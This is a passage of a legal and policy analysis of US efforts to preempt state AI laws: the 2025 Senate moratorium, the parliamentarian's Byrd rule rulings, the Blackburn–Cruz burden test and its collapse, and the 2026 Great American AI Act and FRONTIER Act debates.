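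They added that neither the moratorium nor the rest of the BEAD statute made withdrawing money the only remedy. Finally, they cited *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). In that case, state attorneys general had adopted guidelines for airline advertising, and Texas threatened to sue airlines that did not follow them. The airlines sued first. The Supreme Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act preempted the guidelines on fare advertising and upheld an injunction against enforcing them. Like (q), the act's ban was addressed to states and did not expressly give airlines a right to sue.

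*Morales* does not fully support the argument, however. The airline statute bound every state, while (q) bound only states that accepted a federal grant. The Court also considered whether the threat of enforcement was immediate enough to justify an injunction, but did not discuss whether the airlines needed a right to sue under the statute.

The Court considered who can bring such suits in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015). Health care providers had sued Idaho officials, arguing that the state's Medicaid payments were lower than federal law required. The Court rejected the suit by five votes to four, holding that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override state law, does not itself give anyone a right to sue. Federal courts can still issue injunctions against state officials who violate federal law, but Congress can rule this out, even implicitly. The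 majority found that Congress had done so here, because Medicaid let the federal government withhold money from states and the standard for payments was too vague for judges to apply.

*Armstrong* can be cited on both sides. Like the law in that case, the moratorium let a federal agency withhold money, and its exceptions were vague, which weighs against allowing private suits. But the Court wrote that the power to withhold money might not be enough by itself to exclude private suits, and it reaffirmed that courts can protect people who claim that federal law shields them from state regulation. An AI company trying to stop a state from fining it fits that description better than a health care provider seeking higher payments.

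The Supreme Court's decision in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* on June 26, 2025, gave some support to the argument for agency-only enforcement. The Court held that Medicaid patients could not use a federal civil rights statute to enforce their choice of provider. It explained that laws attaching conditions to federal money rarely create individual rights, and that the usual remedy for a violation is for the government to cut off funds. But a company seeking an injunction against a preempted law does not need to rely on that civil rights statute.

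A company could also have waited for the state to sue and raised preemption as a defense. Arnold and Bullock described both routes in the memo. The defense is safer because a defendant does not need a right to sue. It would still have failed if a court had treated (q) as only a term of the grant, since breaking such a term would cost the state money but leave its law valid.

The memo appears to be partly wrong about which court would hear the defense. It suggests that an out-of-state company sued by a state could move the case to federal court. But federal courts' power to hear cases between citizens of different states does not cover these suits, because a state is not a citizen of any state. Raising a federal defense does not normally allow a defendant to move a case either. Most of these cases would probably have stayed in state court, so companies that wanted a federal judge had a reason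 to sue first.

LawAI's "probably" seems fair for a company facing an imminent penalty, though the courts had not settled how far a grant condition can preempt state law. Even an unsuccessful suit could have delayed enforcement and cost the state money.

### The Byrd rule memo and the parliamentarian's rulings

The pause was harder to present as a budget measure if it gave companies rights against states. The Byrd rule allows changes in spending and in the "terms and conditions" of that spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), the rule does not define that phrase, but parliamentarians have asked whether a provision is necessary or essential to determining how the money is distributed. Eligibility rules usually qualify, but a condition arguably does not if removing it would leave projected spending unchanged.

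Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be a valid condition of a grant. They objected to private lawsuits because companies that had no part in the grant could bring them long after the state took the money, and the suits could invalidate laws without affecting federal spending.

This argument fits the parliamentarians' test well, since blocking private suits would not obviously have changed how much NTIA spent or which states received the money. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike specific words from a bill, and no words in the moratorium expressly created a right to sue. Striking (q) would have removed the pause itself. The memo therefore proposed adding a clause to limit enforcement to the new money. This clause would also have protected states' original grants.

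Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, which LawAI republished from Lawfare, had argued that the House version failed both this test and the "merely incidental" test. He compared the moratorium with a 2021 proposal to raise the minimum wage, which the parliamentarian had advised against even though it would have had substantial budgetary effects. He also thought it absurd to call a nationwide moratorium a necessary condition of giving the Commerce Department $500 million for its own computers.

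The Senate text avoided the second objection by giving money to the states that accepted the pause. Changing a provision's form had also worked in 2015, when the parliamentarian advised that a reconciliation bill could not repeal the requirement to have health insurance but could reduce the penalty for not having it to zero.

Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, cleared the Senate provision on the weekend of June 21. Lawyers at Covington called this a surprise but thought the link to federal spending had helped (*Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill*, Inside Global Tech, 2025). Sources told Axios that the $25 million for negotiating contracts had also helped, and Democratic staff pointed to official estimates that parts of the provision had a small budgetary effect.

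MacDonough met with Cruz and Cantwell on the evening of June 25. The public learned of MacDonough's request for a rewrite partly from Cantwell, whose remarks in The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'* suggest she was unsure exactly what MacDonough had asked for. A source told Axios that the problem was whether the pause was tied to $500 million or $42 billion (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). Cruz's office declined to comment on private consultations and accused Democrats of wishful thinking.

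MacDonough approved the provision again on June 27, and Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* that "the issue is settled." Her approval allowed the moratorium to pass by simple majority but did not determine how a court would interpret it. Public accounts of her review concern the money and do not mention private lawsuits. LawAI noted in its memo that both problems remained in the text as of 2:50 p.m. on June 30. The Blackburn–Cruz version did not include the clause LawAI had proposed to limit enforcement.

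## The Blackburn–Cruz amendment, the Senate vote and later bills

Blackburn objected to the moratorium mainly because of state laws that protect performers and children. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 with the support of its music industry. The act forbids unauthorized use of a person's voice, real or simulated. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorized imitations.

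Blackburn announced her deal with Cruz on June 29, saying he had agreed to exempt laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" from AI's unintended consequences. According to Axios, she then dropped her plan to file an amendment removing the moratorium from the bill.

### The list of exempt laws and the burden test

The new text gave laws such as those on child safety and rights of publicity as examples of generally applicable laws. The list ended with common law, followed by a comma and the burden test, under which an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI in order to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law or regulation."

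If the test applied only to common law, the other laws on the list were safe from the moratorium. Arnold and Bullock thought it applied to all of them, because the comma separated the test from the whole list and not just from its last item. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about a comma in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), where it read a closing phrase as applying to both verbs before it. Arnold and Bullock also thought common law was so general that it was unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a test for common law alone would have had little purpose.

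They then applied the test to the ELVIS Act. They wrote that the act would probably fail because it almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and because AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects.

This step is less certain because whether a burden is disproportionate depends on what it is compared with. Arnold and Bullock compared the burden on AI companies with the burden on everyone else. Tennessee could have compared it with the law's purpose, which the amendment also mentioned, and argued that a law against copying voices has to burden those who copy them. The act's ban on using someone's voice also applies to human impersonators. Its rule about software would have been harder to defend, since most software that imitates voices now uses AI.

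Under the test, general privacy laws could also have lost their protection. For example, a law might require companies to delete a customer's data on request. A shop can erase a line in a database, but a company that has trained a model on the data may need to retrain the model. The law treats both companies the same way, but the AI company could argue that its burden was disproportionate.

Thierer, who defended the compromise for the R Street Institute, considered the list a mere clarification. He acknowledged the debate about the burden test but wrote, "I do not read it that way." He expected the opposite problem, that states would "contort" the exception to pass AI regulations under another name.

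Thierer also defended the decision to name only a few laws. He wrote that a longer list would have led interest groups to demand more exemptions, and that such fights often end with nothing passed. He considered even a five-year pause a good start, but conceded that many questions about enforcement were open and that legislative drafting is "open to considerable interpretation."

The text supports LawAI's reading better than Thierer's, at least on which laws had to pass the test. Thierer did not explain why the test was needed if the amendment only clarified the existing exception, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave words without effect. His worry about disguised AI regulations suggests one purpose, but a test strict enough to catch those might also have caught the ELVIS Act.

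It is less clear whether the act would have failed the test. A court would have hesitated to strike down a type of law that Congress had just listed as exempt. But an AI company would have had a serious argument that the act failed, and Tennessee would have had to answer it in court. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) reported that the amendment would let the state keep enforcing the act, but did not mention this caveat.

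### The end of the deal

Opponents attacked the amendment on June 30, and Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee published thirteen of their statements in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. A coalition of more than 130 organizations argued that many child safety laws "burden AI systems by design" because states wrote them to address problems that algorithms had created. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the burden test a loophole that left even the ELVIS Act subject to the moratorium. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had not consulted it when writing the text.

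Blackburn withdrew her support that night. *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (Neenan, 2025) quotes her as saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal legislation such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which she sponsored, and an online privacy framework. A day earlier, she had been willing to accept the pause before those bills passed and work on them with Cruz in the following months.

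Blackburn then joined Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and Cruz voted against his own provision.

The 99–1 vote makes the opposition look more unanimous than it was, because Cruz and his allies had already lost. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted the moratorium removed, they needed four Republicans to join them. Gross had reported that Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson were likely to oppose it, which would have made Blackburn the fourth. By this count, the deal could have survived with her support, but only narrowly, although Cruz said it would have passed "easily" if she had not backed out.

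### LawAI's influence

ARI and the coalition were making much the same argument the day after Arnold and Bullock published their commentary. The two groups may have taken it from LawAI, but any lawyer who read the burden test closely could have noticed the problem. Cantwell's compilation doesn't include LawAI, and Blackburn didn't mention the burden test in her withdrawal statement. There is too little evidence to credit LawAI with changing her mind or anyone else's.

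Other groups had more obvious political influence. Neenan attributes the opposition to state attorneys general, governors and advocacy groups "across the political spectrum." Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove the moratorium, two days before the burden test existed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had turned against it by June 5. Her opposition mattered because the House had passed the budget bill by a single vote and still needed to approve the Senate's version.

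Some conservatives also thought the moratorium would hurt their own states. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who warned during the Senate debate that small conservative states, unlike California and New York, could not easily refuse the broadband money.

Blackburn's public reasons fit this broader opposition better than LawAI's argument. Her statement was about the lack of federal protections for children and privacy, which correcting the burden test would not have provided. LawAI's reading could still have made the deal harder to defend to the groups she wanted to help, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

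### From the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed it without the provision. President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding.

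Bullock analyzed a leaked draft of the order and wrote that a president acting alone generally cannot preempt state laws, and that the draft did not claim to do so. He thought its funding threat was more likely to affect state legislation, because some states might not want to risk years of delay even if they could eventually win in court.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

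The draft defined development as the work a developer does on a model before deploying it, such as training it, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) or deciding whether it is safe to release. It exempted generally applicable laws and laws about activities on or after deployment. The draft was much narrower than the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment.

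Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models), but opposed it as written because of its preemption clause. He did not object to replacing state laws on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects, which he called one-to-one preemption. But he thought a court would probably read the clause more broadly.

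His argument depended on the words "specifically regulating," which had not appeared in any earlier preemption statute. He compared them with "expressly regulates" in the federal spam email law, which preempts a state law only if that law's text names the forbidden subject. He thought "specifically regulating" could also cover a law that had the effect of regulating model development without mentioning it.

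Bullock supported this functional test with *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law prevented states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Supreme Court held that the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses. Bullock inferred that states could not avoid preemption just by writing a rule about AI deployment if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. But he acknowledged that the preemption language in *Harris* and the other cases he relied on was broader than the draft's.

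In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, Neil Chilson pointed out that Bullock repeatedly described the clause as preempting the regulation of "AI development," although it covered only AI *model* development. A model is the set of numerical values that a computer learns from training data. Few companies train the most advanced models, but many build applications with models that others have trained. A hospital that adds an existing model to its scheduling software is developing an AI system, but it is not developing a model unless it retrains or substantially modifies the existing one.

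Bullock had quoted the clause and the definition with the word "model" included, so he had not misread them completely, but some of his summaries and examples blurred the distinction. The table shows how he and Chilson thought the clause would affect several state laws. It also shows which of those laws *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, listed as affected.

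| State law | Bullock | Chilson | Trahan's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Preempted | Probably preempted | "Federalized" |
| California AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Almost certainly preempted | Partly preempted, probably | Preempted |
| Texas's TRAIGA, on harmful uses of AI | Almost certainly preempted | Preserved | Not listed |
| Colorado's SB 189, on automated decisions | Almost certainly preempted | Mostly preserved | Not listed |
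| Idaho's chatbot safety law | Possibly preempted | Preserved | Not listed |

### The Texas test case

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) prohibits, among other things, developing or distributing an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Bullock cited its rules on development as an example of what the draft would preempt. Chilson answered that those rules concern AI systems, which the draft treated separately from models. He added that the Texas attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

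Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to produce illegal sexual deepfakes of real people and then sells access to it. The draft treats fine-tuning as model development, so the company could argue that Texas could no longer punish it for the fine-tuning. TRAIGA allows Texas to punish the company for that fine-tuning once the system is on sale, so Chilson went too far in saying that the law rules out any enforcement against model development. But Texas could also punish the company for distributing the system, and the draft expressly preserved laws on distributing and offering AI products.

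Chilson therefore has the better argument about TRAIGA, most of which would probably have survived. Most of SB 189, which replaced Colorado's AI Act, would likely have survived too. It imposes some duties on companies that develop automated decision tools or components for them, and only some of those companies develop models.

The draft's stated purpose now gave Chilson's side some textual support as well. Its findings described the aim as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and targeting something is narrower than affecting it. Venzke and Chilson had argued over this distinction in 2025.

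Trahan's list is better evidence for Bullock's view. Her office said the draft would preempt part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. That law concerns the content people get from a deployed product. If the sponsors considered it a rule about model development, a court might read other laws just as broadly.

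ARI also argued in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the clause would have a wide reach. It claimed that a developer can prevent a model from copying an artist's voice or work only by changing its training or removing that artist's data. If so, the clause would put laws like the ELVIS Act at risk again. The claim is overstated for companies that run their own AI services, because they can also block requests or filter outputs. Chilson listed similar measures for chatbots, including disclosures, parental controls and referrals to crisis services. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't rely on such filters, because users can remove them.

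Chilson's other main point was that few existing state laws regulate model development, so even Bullock's functional test would not preempt much. This answers only part of Bullock's objection, because he was more worried about the laws states might pass from 2027 to 2029 as AI became more capable. We can't infer much about those laws from the number in force in 2026.

### Preemption in December 2026

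The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, independent auditing and incident reporting. It lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws as the targets of this restriction. The bill would preserve laws protecting minors, rules for companies that deploy AI, and generally applicable laws.

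This is close to the one-to-one preemption Bullock had said he would accept, and the Texas provisions on child sexual abuse material would almost certainly survive. In a statement released by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters of California, one of the sponsors, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with helping to improve the draft. He did not name LawAI there, and ARI and others had also asked for changes, so the similarity does not show that Bullock's article was responsible.

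As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law broadly preempting state AI regulation, but the administration has continued to try other ways of preempting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

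Colorado had already replaced its AI Act in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January, the bill will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. On November 19, Trahan proposed a further change that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but letting states keep laws that protect people more.

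That would address much of Bullock's concern about future state laws, but courts might still have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require companies to report incidents sooner than the federal rules do but apply the requirement to fewer companies.
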